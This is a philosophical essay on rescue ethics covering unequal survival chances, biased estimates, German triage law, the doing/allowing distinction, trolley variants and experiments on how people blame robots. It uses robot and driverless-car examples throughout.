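In most of the cases so far, a rescuer who reached someone was certain to save them. Real rescues can fail, and one person is often easier to save than the other.

In a well-known example from the film *I, Robot* (2004), two cars plunge into the water, one carrying a man named Del Spooner and the other a girl named Sarah. As The Daily Beast recounts in *Can Robots Make Moral Decisions?* (2016), a robot calculates that Spooner has a 45% chance of survival and Sarah has 11%. It rescues Spooner, who is screaming at it to save Sarah. He later resents the robot, accepting that it made the logical choice but saying that 11% was "more than enough" and that a human being would have known that.

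### Four rules for the robot

Suppose that each figure is the person's chance of living if the robot goes to them, and that whoever it leaves will die. The robot could follow any of these rules:

| Rule | Chance that the robot goes to Spooner | Spooner's overall chance | Sarah's overall chance | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the better chance | 100% | 45% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50% | 22.5% | 5.5% | 0.28 |
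| Draw in proportion to the chances | 80% | 36% | 2% | 0.38 |
| Equalise the overall chances | 20% | 9% | 9% | 0.18 |

Choosing the person with the better chance of survival gives weight only to the number of people who live. A coin toss gives Spooner and Sarah the same chance of a rescue attempt, but not of surviving. A proportional draw, with 45 tickets for Spooner and 11 for Sarah, is a compromise. To equalise their chances of surviving, the robot has to swap the tickets, giving Spooner 11 and Sarah 45.

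Equalising is the hardest rule to defend, because the less likely a person is to survive, the more often the robot goes to them. If Sarah's chance were only 1%, the robot would go to her 45 times out of 46, and each would have about a 1% chance of living. Compared with a fair coin, this would raise Sarah's chance by about half a percentage point and lower Spooner's by more than 21 points.

The proportional draw has the opposite fault, because it counts the difference in their chances of survival twice. Sarah is about a quarter as likely as Spooner to survive a rescue attempt, and also about a quarter as likely to get one, so her overall chance of living is about 2%, one-seventeenth of his. *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases* objects that a weighted lottery seems deceptive when it shows somebody only negligible respect. Adams argues in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*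 that a proportional lottery fails to treat everyone with equal respect. Both papers discuss groups of different sizes, but Sarah's 2% chance is a good example of negligible respect.

A coin toss has a better claim to fairness. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that it is the only fair way to choose between five people and one, but that the rescuer should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness. In the film, tossing a coin loses only 0.17 of a life on average, compared with two lives when there are five people against one. But it also gives Sarah only a 5.5% chance of living, compared with 50% for the one person facing five. Relative to the chance of survival it gives the person it is meant to help, the coin loses about three-quarters as many lives here as it does against a group of five.

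### Was 11% enough?

Spooner may have been thinking of Sarah's age, but if he could expect another 40 years and she another 70, rescuing him would gain 18 years on average and rescuing her would gain fewer than 8. The expected gain would favour her only if she had more than four times as many years left as he did. Someone who thinks the robot should have rescued her because she was a child needs a different argument, such as the fair innings view that Spooner had already had more of his share of life.

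Spooner's order to the robot is a better reason. An adult can give up his own claim to rescue, and if he meant what he screamed, only Sarah's claim was left. A rescuer might doubt that a drowning man can make a considered decision, but Spooner did not change his mind once he was safe.

The words "more than enough" suggest instead that chances stop mattering above some threshold. On this view, everyone with a real chance of survival has an equal claim to rescue, even if some have much better chances than others. This avoids sending a rescuer after someone who is almost certain to die, but somebody has to set the threshold, and ignoring differences in chances above it may lead to more deaths.

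### Small differences

Lawlor takes the same pluralist view of chances of success as he does of numbers. In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* (Lawlor, 2006), he imagines a rescuer with a 10% chance of saving Smith from drowning and a 20% chance of saving Jones. Most people would probably say she should try to save Jones. Lawlor argues that Taurek would have to toss a coin here too, because Taurek would again ask for whom it is better that she tries to save Jones.

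Lawlor then changes the figures:

- Smith has a 19.9% chance and Jones has 20%.
- Smith has a 0.01% chance and Jones has 99.99%.

Taurek would toss a coin in both cases, and a rescuer who always takes the better chance would go to Jones in both. Lawlor thinks that many people would toss a coin in the first case but not in the second. If so, they seem to value both a successful rescue and giving Smith some chance. In the first case, tossing a coin loses on average one more life in every 2,000 rescues than always going to Jones, and gives Smith about a 10% chance of living. In the second, it loses almost one more life in every two rescues, and gives Smith almost no chance of living.

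Someone who always takes the better chance can explain part of this reaction by saying that going to Smith in the first case would be a mistake, but one too small for anyone to feel strongly about. This explains why people might not mind a coin toss, but not why some would think it better than going straight to Jones.

Lawlor also considers an objection to valuing equal chances. The rescuer could tie bricks to her feet before swimming to Jones, which would cut his chance from 20% to 10% and make it equal to Smith's. Lawlor replies that Taurek was discussing a particular case in which rescue was certain to succeed, not proposing a general principle of equality. That reply is rather narrow. A stronger one is that the bricks help nobody. If the rescuer tosses a fair coin, they reduce Jones's overall chance from 10% to 5% and leave Smith's at 5%. A believer in equal chances never needs the bricks,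 because the rescuer could give each man a chance of about 6.7% by going to Smith two times out of three, although this would save fewer people on average than a coin toss without bricks.

Berndt (2011), in *Should the probabilities count?*, is less hopeful about lotteries. She argues that when chances of success differ, both a coin toss and a lottery lead to an "awkward conclusion" in which probabilities count in a problematic way, and that attempts to avoid this conclusion also run into difficulties. For people who don't want to add up claims, she proposes another rule that always gives the same result as maximising expected value, which in these cases means saving the most people on average.

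With only two people, someone could reach that answer by comparing individual complaints, without adding anything up. Sarah can complain that the robot denied her an 11% chance, but Spooner could have complained about losing a 45% chance if the robot had saved Sarah. But suppose five people each have a 10% chance and one person has a 45% chance. Going to the five saves 0.5 people on average, and going to the one saves 0.45, so Berndt's rule favours the five. A rule that only compared complaints one at a time would favour the one person, who has by far the strongest complaint.

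Suppose that Spooner's chance is 45% and Sarah's is 44%. Tossing a coin saves, on average, one fewer life in every 200 such rescues than going straight to Spooner, but it gives Sarah a 22% chance instead of none. Most people would probably accept that loss in a single rescue, and Lawlor's view can explain why. That reason no longer applies if the rescuer knows only that the chance is 45% on the left and 44% on the right, and not who is where. Going left then slightly improves both people's chances, as the quicker route did for Hare's two men in the fog.

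### When the estimates are wrong

A robot's estimate of a 45% chance of success may not be accurate to the nearest percentage point. Suppose its estimates are typically off by about five points, and the errors for the two people are independent. If the errors follow a bell curve and the robot has no other information, the person whose estimate is one point higher has the better chance only about 56% of the time. With a gap of 34 points, the robot is almost certain to be right about who has the better chance.

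If the one-point gap is the robot's best guess, choosing the person with the higher estimate saves slightly more people on average than tossing a coin, even when the estimates contain random errors. But it is hard to tell the other person that they must have no chance because of a difference that is almost as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one.

Errors that consistently count against one group are worse. Suppose a robot underestimates every disabled swimmer's chance by ten points, and chooses between a disabled swimmer and another swimmer in two kinds of case:

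| True chances | Robot's estimates | Whom the robot tries to save | Expected number saved | With a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled swimmer 45%, other swimmer 40% | 35% and 40% | The other swimmer | 0.40 | 0.425 |
| Disabled swimmer 40%, other swimmer 45% | 30% and 45% | The other swimmer | 0.45 | 0.425 |

If the two cases are equally common, the robot saves 0.425 people per rescue on average, exactly as many as it would by flipping a coin. But it never goes to the disabled swimmer, so disabled people lose the chance of rescue that a coin flip would give them.

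Correcting the estimates would be better than tossing a coin, since an accurate robot would save an average of 0.45 people per rescue. A designer who suspects a bias but can't measure it could instead tell the robot to toss a coin whenever the gap between two estimates is smaller than the largest bias she thinks likely. With a margin of 15 points, the robot would toss a coin if the estimates were 45% and 31%, but choose the person with the better chance if they were 45% and 29%. This sudden change is awkward, and if a gap of 14 points were real, tossing a coin would save an average of seven fewer people in every 100 rescues. The margin should therefore reflect actual doubt about the estimates rather than a general dislike of ranking people.

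### Looking before acting

A rescuer may know that one swimmer has a better chance of being saved but not know which one. She can go to one of them at once or first take a moment to find out, but the delay reduces her chance of saving either.

Call the better chance h and the gap between the chances g, and suppose that looking costs each swimmer c.

1. If she goes at once, she is equally likely to choose either swimmer. Their chances are h and h − g, so her average chance of success is h − g/2.
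2. If she looks first and learns who is better placed, her chance is h − c.
3. Looking therefore pays only if g/2 is greater than c.

The chances in the film, 45% and 11%, differ by 34 points. A rescuer who goes at once, without looking to see who has the better chance, saves 0.28 people on average. If looking lowers each person's chance by five points, it still raises the average to 0.40. But if the chances are 45% and 39%, going at once saves 0.42 people on average, and looking reduces that to 0.40. If each second in cold water lowers the chances by two points, looking is worthwhile if it takes less than 8.5 seconds in the first case and less than 1.5 seconds in the second.

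The rescuer usually won't know the gap between the swimmers' chances before she looks, so she has to use the average gap she expects. She may also misread what she sees. If the gap is 34 points and she identifies the better-placed swimmer correctly 80% of the time, looking is worthwhile only if the delay lowers the chance of a rescue by less than about 10 points, rather than 17. A quick glance that is usually right can therefore be better than a careful examination.

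If neither swimmer knows who is better placed, both would want the rescuer to look first whenever doing so raises the overall chance of a rescue. With the film's figures, and a delay that lowers the chance of success by five percentage points, each swimmer has a 14% chance of being saved if she goes at once and a 20% chance if she looks first. A rescuer who will toss a coin whatever she learns should not look, because the delay makes a rescue less likely and the information won't affect her choice.

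A machine can calculate almost instantly, but it may still have to move for a better view or wait for a clearer image. It can sometimes keep looking as it starts to move, especially if both people are in roughly the same direction. It should then change course only for a strong reason, or it may dither as Winfield's robot did.

### Is the choice really forced?

All these calculations assume that whoever the rescuer leaves will die. If that person might survive anyway, comparing the chances of a successful rescue can give the wrong answer. Suppose Spooner has a 40% chance of getting out of his car by himself and a 45% chance with the robot's help, while Sarah has no chance without the robot and an 11% chance with it. On average, 0.45 people survive if the robot goes to Spooner and 0.51 if it goes to Sarah, because Spooner keeps his 40% chance. The robot should then save Sarah, as Spooner tells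 it to, even though his chance of surviving with its help is about four times hers.

The same can happen if the rescuer has a small chance of reaching both people. Suppose the left swimmer has a 45% chance of surviving if the rescuer goes to her first, and the right swimmer has 40%. The left swimmer is holding on to a rope, so she would still have a 10% chance if the rescuer came for her second. The right swimmer is going under and would have none.

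| Whom the rescuer reaches first | Left swimmer's chance | Right swimmer's chance | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left swimmer | 45% | 0% | 0.45 |
| The right swimmer | 10% | 40% | 0.50 |

The rescuer should go right first, even though the left swimmer is easier to save, because waiting would lower the right swimmer's chance of rescue by 40 percentage points and the left swimmer's by 35. Going right first also gives both swimmers some chance, so people who care about fairness have a reason to agree. If the gap between their first chances were 34 points, as in the film, a 10% second chance for the left swimmer would not be enough to justify going right first.

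A program that can only choose between "save left" and "save right" would never find this plan.

Looking for a way to save both people can also reduce the chance of saving either. Suppose two swimmers each have an 80% chance of survival if the rescuer goes to them at once. Searching for a second lifebuoy would lower both chances to 75%, with a 10% chance of finding one and being able to try to save both. Acting at once saves 0.80 people on average, while searching first saves 0.825. With Spooner and Sarah, the same search would reduce the average from 0.45 to about 0.41, because a second lifebuoy adds much less when the second person would probably die even with it.

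### Survival chances in triage

Hospitals face these problems when they run out of intensive-care beds and doctors must decide who gets one, a process known as triage. In December 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on a complaint by disabled people who feared that doctors would pass them over in the pandemic. Dederer (2021) explains in *Keine Triage ohne gesetzliche Grundlage* that the court explicitly decided only that legislators must prevent people from losing out in triage because of a disability. The German parliament responded in November 2022 by adding section 5c to the Infection Protection Act.

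The Bundestag's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Infektionsschutzgesetzes* (2022) allowed doctors to allocate beds only by patients' current and short-term chances of survival. Doctors could not consider age, disability, frailty, quality of life or longer-term life expectancy unless these factors affected those chances. Other illnesses counted only if they considerably reduced the patient's short-term chance of surviving the current one. A patient likely to live six months and one likely to live ten years would therefore have had equal claims if both were equally likely to survive the immediate illness. Harris would have welcomed that result, but someone who thinks the number of years saved should count would not have.

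The law also required doctors to check that they had to choose between patients. It applied only when a shortage caused by an infectious disease left a hospital unable to treat all its patients, and they could not get intensive care elsewhere, for instance because they were too ill to move or other hospitals had no room.

Two experienced intensive-care specialists had to examine the patients independently and agree. If they disagreed, a third specialist examined the patients and the majority decided. When a patient had a disability or another illness, the doctors also had to consider the opinion of someone with relevant expertise. These checks take time, but they make it harder for one doctor's prejudice to pass as a low estimate of a patient's chances. The law set no minimum difference in chances and gave no procedure for a tie, so on a literal reading a one-point difference could decide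 who got the bed.

Doctors challenged the law, and on 23 September 2025 the Constitutional Court declared section 5c void. *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the official notice in the Bundesgesetzblatt, states that the section was incompatible with the constitutional protection of occupational freedom. The Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025) explains that the court found the federal government had no power to regulate triage in this way. Two of the eight judges dissented. The court did not decide whether survival chances were the right criterion, and its 2021 ruling still requires legislators to protect disabled patients.

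In June 2026, the health ministers of Germany's states agreed that the country needed a new legal basis for triage. They decided to commission a legal opinion on whether the states could provide it or a federal law was necessary, according to their minutes (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift*, 2026).

Germany's disability council, the Deutscher Behindertenrat, had already proposed a different use of survival chances in April. Its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* accepts that doctors may ask whether a patient has a real chance of surviving intensive care. But if several patients do, it says doctors must not rank them by their chances, because this carries a particular risk of discrimination. This is close to Spooner's view that 11% was enough.

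The council's worry is reasonable when doctors' estimates are biased, as the example of the disabled swimmers shows. But if two patients' true chances are 60% and 30%, choosing between them at random saves 0.45 people on average, while choosing the patient with the better chance saves 0.60. A bias would have to be large to justify ignoring that gap. Independent examinations and a margin for error would reduce much of the risk of bias while still letting doctors act on large differences.

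The council also wants to keep section 5c's ban on taking a bed from a patient whose treatment still makes medical sense. Under such a ban, a patient with a 10% chance keeps the last bed even if someone with an 80% chance arrives an hour later.

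## Acting and refraining

A ban on taking a bed away from a patient makes sense only if taking it away is worse than never having provided it. Many people think it is, because they believe doing harm is worse than allowing it. But this distinction doesn't help the rescuer on the pier decide which way to throw, because either way she allows one swimmer to drown and harms neither.

The distinction between acting and refraining also does not excuse the rescuer if she saves neither swimmer. We usually excuse people for allowing a death because preventing it would have required too great a sacrifice or because somebody else needed their help, and neither reason applies to a rescuer who leaves the lifebuoy on its hook. The distinction begins to matter when a rescue would hurt someone, or when the rescuer has started to help one person and could still switch to another.

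### Foot's two rescues

In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), Foot compared two drives to a beach where the tide is about to drown five people. On the first, the driver can reach the five in time only by leaving someone in danger elsewhere to die. On the second, he can reach them only by running over a man trapped on the narrow road. In both cases, driving on would save five people and one would die. Foot thought the driver may leave the person elsewhere to die, but must not run over the man in the road.

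The driver presses the accelerator on both drives, so the difference can't be that he acts on one and does nothing on the other. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard warns against equating the distinction between doing and allowing with the distinction between action and inaction. She also thinks it is a mistake to assume that, when an agent does harm, the harm would not have happened without him. If a second jeep was close behind and would have hit the trapped man anyway, the driver who reached him first still killed him.

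Foot explained the difference in terms of the chain of events that leads to the harm. An agent does harm by starting such a chain or keeping it going, and allows harm by failing to stop a chain already under way or by removing something that was holding it back. The person the driver leaves behind was already in danger, while the man stuck in the road was safe until the jeep arrived. Foot added that people have a right not to be interfered with and a separate right to be helped, and that interfering with someone requires more justification than withholding help.

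Woollard considers this the most promising account, but thinks it needs to be developed to explain when someone's behaviour is part of the chain of events and when it is only part of the background. Her own answer relies partly on "normal presuppositions", roughly what people take for granted about how things usually go. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), a review of her book, objects that this answer seems unable to account for some clear cases of doing harm.

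### Why doing harm might be worse

A precise definition of the difference would not explain why it matters. Woollard's book argues that a person's body belongs to that person, and that this would mean very little if others could use or destroy it whenever doing so helped more people. The driver who runs over the trapped man takes something that belonged to him, while the driver who passes someone by takes nothing. The same idea limits what rescuers can be required to give up, since their bodies would hardly belong to them if anyone in need could demand any sacrifice.

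The essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* doubts that victims have any reason to care whether they are killed or left to die. Maria is driving to hospital and will die if she arrives late. In one version, Wilfred lies injured beside the road and will die unless she stops to help. In the other, he is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can arrive in time only by driving over him. Most people would let Maria save herself in the first version but not in the second. Suppose she sees Wilfred from far away and can't yet tell which version she is in. Her life depends on the answer, but Wilfred would give up nothing to die in one way rather than the other. If he has no preference, it is hard to say for whose sake Maria must die in the bridge version.

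Part of the answer is that we should also compare each of Wilfred's deaths with what would have happened to him without Maria. On the bridge he would have been fine if she had never come, while beside the road he would have died anyway. He has good reason to want other people's emergencies not to leave him worse off than he would have been without them. This may be only a defence of the distinction by the benefits of a shared rule, which the essay does not object to. It does at least give Wilfred something to care about, though it is still hard to explain why that should be worth Maria's life.

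James Rachels, who compared a man who drowns his young cousin with one who watches his cousin drown, rejected the moral distinction between acting and refraining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rejecting it would mean that there is no moral objection to active euthanasia wherever passive euthanasia is permissible, or to bombing innocent civilians whenever that would minimise the number of deaths in a war. It would also mean that there should be an outcry over the millions of children whose deaths from malnutrition, dehydration and measles we fail to prevent. Many people would accept the conclusions about euthanasia and child deaths, but few would accept the one about bombing. Foot's driver would also be free to run over the man in the road. Even if the distinction makes no difference in Rachels's example, where both men want the boy dead, it is harder to believe that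 it never makes a difference.

Woollard has another defence of the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which doesn't depend on what victims care about. *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement* argues that nobody can keep track of everything that might go wrong because of what they do or fail to do, so morality can only require people to look out for harms that are fairly easy to notice. Woollard argues that the distinction, as the philosopher Jonathan Bennett draws it, bears on which harms those are. On Bennett's analysis, a person does a harm if only a few of her options would have led to it, and allows it if nearly all of them would have let it happen. A driver, for example, can more easily look out for the few people who might be in front of her car than for the countless people she is not saving.

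This defence is weaker for a machine. A robot lifeguard with cameras along the whole beach can watch every swimmer at once, so it has less excuse than a person for missing one. But the man in the road has the same claim to his own body however good the cameras are.

A constraint on doing harm can also be too broad. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, mention a problem that Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill raised about the distant future. Even a trip to the shops changes who meets whom, and over the centuries it will probably lead to serious harms as well as great benefits. If doing harm is especially bad and doing good is not especially good, the benefits don't cancel out the harms, and the safest course is to do as little as possible. A robot whose constraint covered every remote effect of its movements would therefore stay still.

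### Thomson's third option

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson changed her mind about the bystander at the switch after adding a third track to the case. The bystander can do nothing and let the five die, turn the trolley right and kill one workman, or turn it left and kill himself. Giving up his life would be admirable, but morality does not require it. Thomson argued that if he is unwilling to die to save the five, he can't decently make the workman die instead. And if he may not kill the workman when he could sacrifice himself, it is hard to see why he may do so when there is no third track.

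Some bystanders would willingly die for the five. Thomson thought that even they could not assume the workman was equally generous.

Kamm explains that Thomson came to think the difference between killing and letting die might remove the trolley problem. Foot's tram driver will kill either five people or one, so he should kill one. The bystander must choose between killing one and letting five die, so he should leave the switch alone, just as he should not push the heavy man off the footbridge. A summary from Oxford University Press calls the trolley problem a "nonproblem" on this view.

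The argument from the third track is supposed to support the distinction between killing and letting die, but it relies heavily on that distinction. Hardly anyone would call a rescuer on the pier a hypocrite if she threw the lifebuoy to five swimmers and left a sixth to drown, even though she would not give her own life for the five. Thomson could reply that the rescuer takes nothing from the sixth swimmer, because the lifebuoy was never his, whereas whoever turns the trolley takes the workman's life. That reply is fair, but it works only for someone who already thinks that killing and letting die are very different.

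If a robot at the switch can stop the trolley by parking itself on the track, it should take this third option, which requires no heroism because it destroys only a machine. If it can't, nobody can accuse it of forcing on the workman a sacrifice that it refused to make itself, but the workman still hasn't agreed to die.

Thomson's change of mind does not affect what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail. Software in full control of the car is like Foot's driver, and Thomson still thought that the driver should steer towards the one. The change does matter if a human is driving towards five people and an automatic system can seize the wheel and steer into one. That system is more like the bystander, so on Thomson's later view it should not intervene.

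### Taking back a rope

Suppose the rescuer has thrown a rope to the swimmer on the left when two more people surface on the right. If she takes the rope back and throws it to them, does she kill the first swimmer or let him drown?

Foot's account suggests that she lets him drown, because the sea was already threatening him and she only removes what was holding it back. But an enemy who ran along the pier and cut the rope would also remove an obstacle to the threat, and he would clearly be a killer. In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993), the philosopher Jeff McMahan tried to explain such differences by asking whether the person who withdraws the help is the one who provided it, whether the help has begun to work, and whether it would continue without further effort.

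| Where the rope is | What the rescuer does | McMahan's factors suggest |
|---|---|---|
| In the air, out of the swimmer's reach | Pulls it back | Letting die, since the help has not begun to work |
| In his hands, while she hauls him in | Stops hauling and lets go | Letting die, since the help needs her continued effort |
| Tied to the pier, holding him up until a boat comes | Unties it | Killing, since he would have been safe without her |

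In the first row, she may take back the rope for the same reasons that allow her to choose the two swimmers before throwing it. If numbers count, she probably must take it back. The case in the last row is more like running someone over. The middle case is harder to judge because the rope can't help the other two while the left swimmer is holding it. She can stop hauling without killing him, but then she has to pull the rope out of his hands, which looks much more like an attack.

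The essay about Maria and Wilfred uses another of McMahan's examples to suggest that the distinction may not be worth drawing. Your financial adviser wrongly thinks you want to make a donation that would save a life, and he is on his way to make it when you phone to stop him. If stopping him counts as killing, cancelling a standing donation is far worse than never setting one up. McMahan's factors avoid this result, since the money is yours and has not yet reached anyone. But the factors are starting to look like a list of exceptions. It is also uncomfortable that the left swimmer's position can change so much in the half second he takes to grab a rope.

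It can also matter whether the rescuer caused the danger. Suppose she carelessly knocked the left swimmer into the water. If she leaves him there, she will have killed him, although all she does now is fail to help. Woollard and colleagues report Nathan Hanna's argument that it is hard to place this failure between doing harm and merely allowing it. Reasons for thinking it worse than merely allowing harm tend to imply that it is as bad as doing harm, and reasons for thinking it less bad than doing harm tend to imply that it is no worse than allowing it. If it were as bad as doing harm, she might have to save the man she knocked in rather than five people whom somebody else pushed. That seems wrong, but so does treating him like any other stranger. The same problem would arise for a self-driving car that had just caused a crash and could call for help or protect only some of the injured.

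### Conflicting duties in German law

German criminal lawyers have to give definite answers in such cases. They treat a conflict between two duties to rescue differently from a conflict between a duty to rescue and a duty not to harm.

Under German law, when two duties to rescue conflict and are equally strong, a person who fulfils either one acts lawfully. In the standard example, a father who can save only one of his two drowning children may choose either, without drawing lots. If the duties are unequal, he must fulfil the stronger one, so on the usual view a father has to save his own child before a stranger's. On the prevailing view, numbers do not make a duty stronger, because the law does not weigh lives against each other. A rescuer who saved one stranger and left five to drown would therefore probably commit no crime, and Taurek likewise held that such a choice is morally permissible.

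Someone who harms one person to rescue another needs a different justification. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code permits an otherwise unlawful act in an emergency only if the interest the act protects substantially outweighs the one it damages. Under this rule, several lives do not outweigh one, so killing one person to save five is unlawful. In 1951, sixteen years before Foot's tram case, the lawyer Hans Welzel discussed a railwayman who diverts a train. Many German lawyers would excuse such a person from punishment, but most still hold that he acts unlawfully.

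According to the textbooks, a rescuer who pulls the rope back before the swimmer can reach it has only failed to rescue him, but taking it away once he has hold of it counts as actively harming him. So she may lawfully switch to the other two swimmers only until the rope reaches his hands.

Germany's national ethics council applied the same reasoning to ventilators in March 2020. If two patients need the last free ventilator, the doctor cannot treat both and may lawfully choose one. If one patient is already on it and still benefits from it, the council held that doctors could not lawfully take it away to save somebody else, but thought a court might be lenient with a doctor who did so in good conscience. Some German lawyers disagree, since a doctor who stops treatment could also be said to stop helping. McMahan's factors give their view some support, because intensive care needs constant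 work from staff.

American law is less uniform. Lyons (2013) notes that law and ethics have traditionally forbidden killing innocent people even when some will die whatever happens, but that the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American states, sometimes allows it. A robot that followed the law might therefore be forbidden to pull a switch in Germany but allowed to in parts of the United States.

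### All or nothing

The rescuer on the pier risks nothing. If a rescue required a great sacrifice from her, she would often be permitted to refrain, but this permission has a puzzling limit.

In a case from the philosopher Joe Horton, two people are trapped in a collapsing building. A passer-by can hold open a way out, but the weight will crush both her arms. For the same sacrifice she can hold open a gap big enough for one person or for both. Three judgments seem right:

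- She may stay outside and save nobody.
- It would be wrong to save only one, because the other would die for nothing.
- Saving one is no worse than saving nobody.

But if a woman may stay outside and it is wrong for her to save only one person, it seems she ought to save nobody rather than one. That would be terrible advice for a woman willing to lose her arms to save one of the people inside.

Horton's solution is that the passer-by may stay outside only if she is unwilling to make the sacrifice, and must save both if she is willing. In *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* (supererogation means doing more good than morality requires), Daniel Muñoz keeps all three judgments and denies that a wrong act must be worse than a permissible one. He holds that permissibility depends on reasons, which count in favour of an act, and on prerogatives, which can make an act permissible without counting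 in its favour. On his account, the passer-by has a strong prerogative to keep her arms.

| | Save nobody | Save one | Save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Prerogative | 10 | 0 | 0 |

An act is wrong if the reasons for an alternative outweigh the act's own reasons and prerogative combined. The reasons for saving both people score 10. Saving one has a combined total of 5, so it is wrong, while saving nobody has a total of 11, so she may stay outside. There is still more reason to save one person than nobody, and a friend who could not persuade her to save both should encourage her to save one.

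Ranking the options on a single scale would not work, because any threshold low enough to permit saving nobody would also permit saving one person, which ranks higher. A program that scores only danger, like Winfield's consequence engine, cannot represent a prerogative.

A robot may not need a prerogative. If it has no interests of its own, its prerogative in the table drops from 10 to 0, the total for saving nobody becomes 1, and saving both people is required. A robot that could hold up the roof and let its arms break would then have no excuse for staying outside or for saving only one person.

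The owner's loss of an expensive machine is a weak excuse for letting two people die. A better reason for holding back is that the robot might be the only one in the area, and a wrecked robot can't help the next person. This reason concerns other people's lives, so the program can weigh it like any other danger. Someone else at the scene can also have a prerogative. A robot that would lose nothing itself is not permitted to make a human bystander lose her arms, however many people this would save.

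### People in suitcases

In the cases so far, the person whom a rescue would harm has had nothing to gain from it. Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, describes a version of the footbridge case in which everyone seems to gain. A, B and C are each trapped in a suitcase. A trolley is heading for two of the suitcases, and the third is on a footbridge above the track. Somebody has shuffled the suitcases, so nobody knows who is where. An agent can push a lever that topples the third suitcase onto the track, which would kill the person inside but stop the trolley before it reached the other two.

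If the agent does nothing, two of the three people will die, so each has a 2/3 chance of death. If she pushes the lever, one will die, and each person's risk falls to 1/3. All three would want her to push, but she would still be killing someone.

Kowalczyk compares five views of this opaque case and of a transparent version. "Deontology" here means any moral view that includes constraints.

| View | Opaque case | Transparent case |
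|---|---|---|
| Permissivism: there are no constraints | Push | Push |
| Ex-post deontology: the constraint holds even if breaking it would improve everyone's prospects | Don't push | Don't push |
| Ex-ante deontology: the constraint gives way if breaking it would improve everyone's prospects | Push | Don't push |
| Hare's view | Push | Either |
| Setiya's view | Either | Don't push |

Ex-ante deontology is an appealing compromise. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended constraints by pointing out that a person sacrificed for others gets nothing in return. In the opaque case, everyone runs the risk of being the one who dies but gets a better chance of living in return.

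Kowalczyk objects to the compromise with a case that takes longer. At noon the agent starts pushing a rusty lever, which she must keep pushing until the trolley arrives at 1.15. By 1 o'clock everyone will have peeked out, and she will know who is on the footbridge. Suppose it is A. Pushing is no longer in A's interest, so she stops. The two people on the track die, and A is left mildly traumatised by realising how close he came to dying. She knew at noon that it would end this way whoever was on the footbridge. If she had walked away then, the same two people would have died and A would have been spared the shock. Hare's and Setiya's views allow this pointless sequence, though they do not require it.

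The agent could avoid this by looking ahead and, since she knows she will stop, never starting. Kowalczyk then changes the case again so that the lever is well oiled and the agent can use it at noon or at 1 o'clock. If she uses it at noon, the two survivors must listen to an hour of screaming. An agent who looks ahead knows that she would refuse to use it at 1, once she knew who was on the footbridge, so she uses it at noon. Using it at 1 would have saved the same people without the screaming, so in effect she harms the survivors to avoid finding out whom she is killing.

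The agent could instead make a plan at noon and stick to it. Thomson defended a view like this in 1990, before changing her mind about the bystander. She allowed a killing if it had once been to the advantage of everyone in the group and all that had changed was that it had become clear who would die. This removes the pointless trauma, but it makes the distant past matter too much. If an agent foresaw in 1990 that A, B and C would be in this situation in 2020, whether she may kill A in 2020 would depend on whether she had also foreseen that A would be on the footbridge.

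That leaves the view that she must never push, even in the opaque case. Against it, Kowalczyk adapts an argument of Hare's that works much like Barnett's 64 plans. Beside the first track is a second with its own trolley, its own footbridge and three suitcases full of sand. Button *a* moves A to the matching position at the second track, where the suitcase on the footbridge will fall and stop the trolley. This cuts A's risk from 2/3 to 1/3 and affects nobody else. Buttons *b* and *c* do the same for B and C. The comparisons then run in a circle:

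1. Pressing *a* is better than pressing nothing, because it is better for A.
2. Pressing *a* and *b* is better than pressing only *a*, because it is better for B.
3. Pressing all three is better than pressing only *a* and *b*, because it is better for C.
4. But pressing all three has the same result as pushing the lever, so someone who thinks the lever is forbidden must prefer pressing nothing.

Kowalczyk then adds a timer to show that an agent who reasons this way can choose an option that is worse for one person and better for nobody. He concludes that we should give up constraints.

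Mahtani's puzzle about names casts doubt on whether pushing the lever is in everyone's interest. Kowalczyk replies that we could rewrite the case so that a genuinely random process shuffles the suitcases after the agent has committed herself. In that version, when she decides, there is not yet any fact about who will be on the footbridge.

Another reply appeals to consent. A constraint usually lifts if the person it protects agrees, and all three people in the suitcases presumably would. The agent might therefore compare herself to a surgeon operating on an unconscious patient who would want the operation. When A looks out at 1 o'clock and begs her to stop, she stops, as a surgeon should if the patient wakes up and refuses. This makes her look less fickle, but it does not justify the compromise, because she already knew at noon that whoever was on the footbridge would refuse. If presumed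 consent does not count when she knows the person will withdraw it within the hour, it is hard to see why it should count in the original case, where the person on the footbridge would also refuse if he knew where he was.

A defender of constraints should therefore probably reject pushing in every case and accept that this sometimes makes everyone's prospects worse. This is a real drawback, and Kowalczyk is right that it is hard to reconcile with the claim that constraints show special respect for each individual. But his own view also has a drawback, since it requires the agent to topple A onto the track when everyone can see that it is A. Many people will be more confident that this is wrong than they are about principles for levers and timers.

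### Blaming a robot that holds back

Psychologists have tested whether people want robots to keep to the same constraints as humans. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues gave 316 people a story in which a runaway train carrying four miners through a coal mine is about to hit a wall. Either a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" can switch it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Participants found switching the train more permissible for the robot than for the repairman. They blamed the repairman considerably more for acting than for holding back, but blamed the robot almost equally for either.

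Malle, Scheutz and colleagues later ran three more experiments, reported in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, this time with pictures of the agents. In two of them, people on average blamed a mechanical-looking robot slightly more for holding back than for acting. They rated blame on a slider from none to the most possible.

| | Human acts | Human holds back | Robot acts | Robot holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
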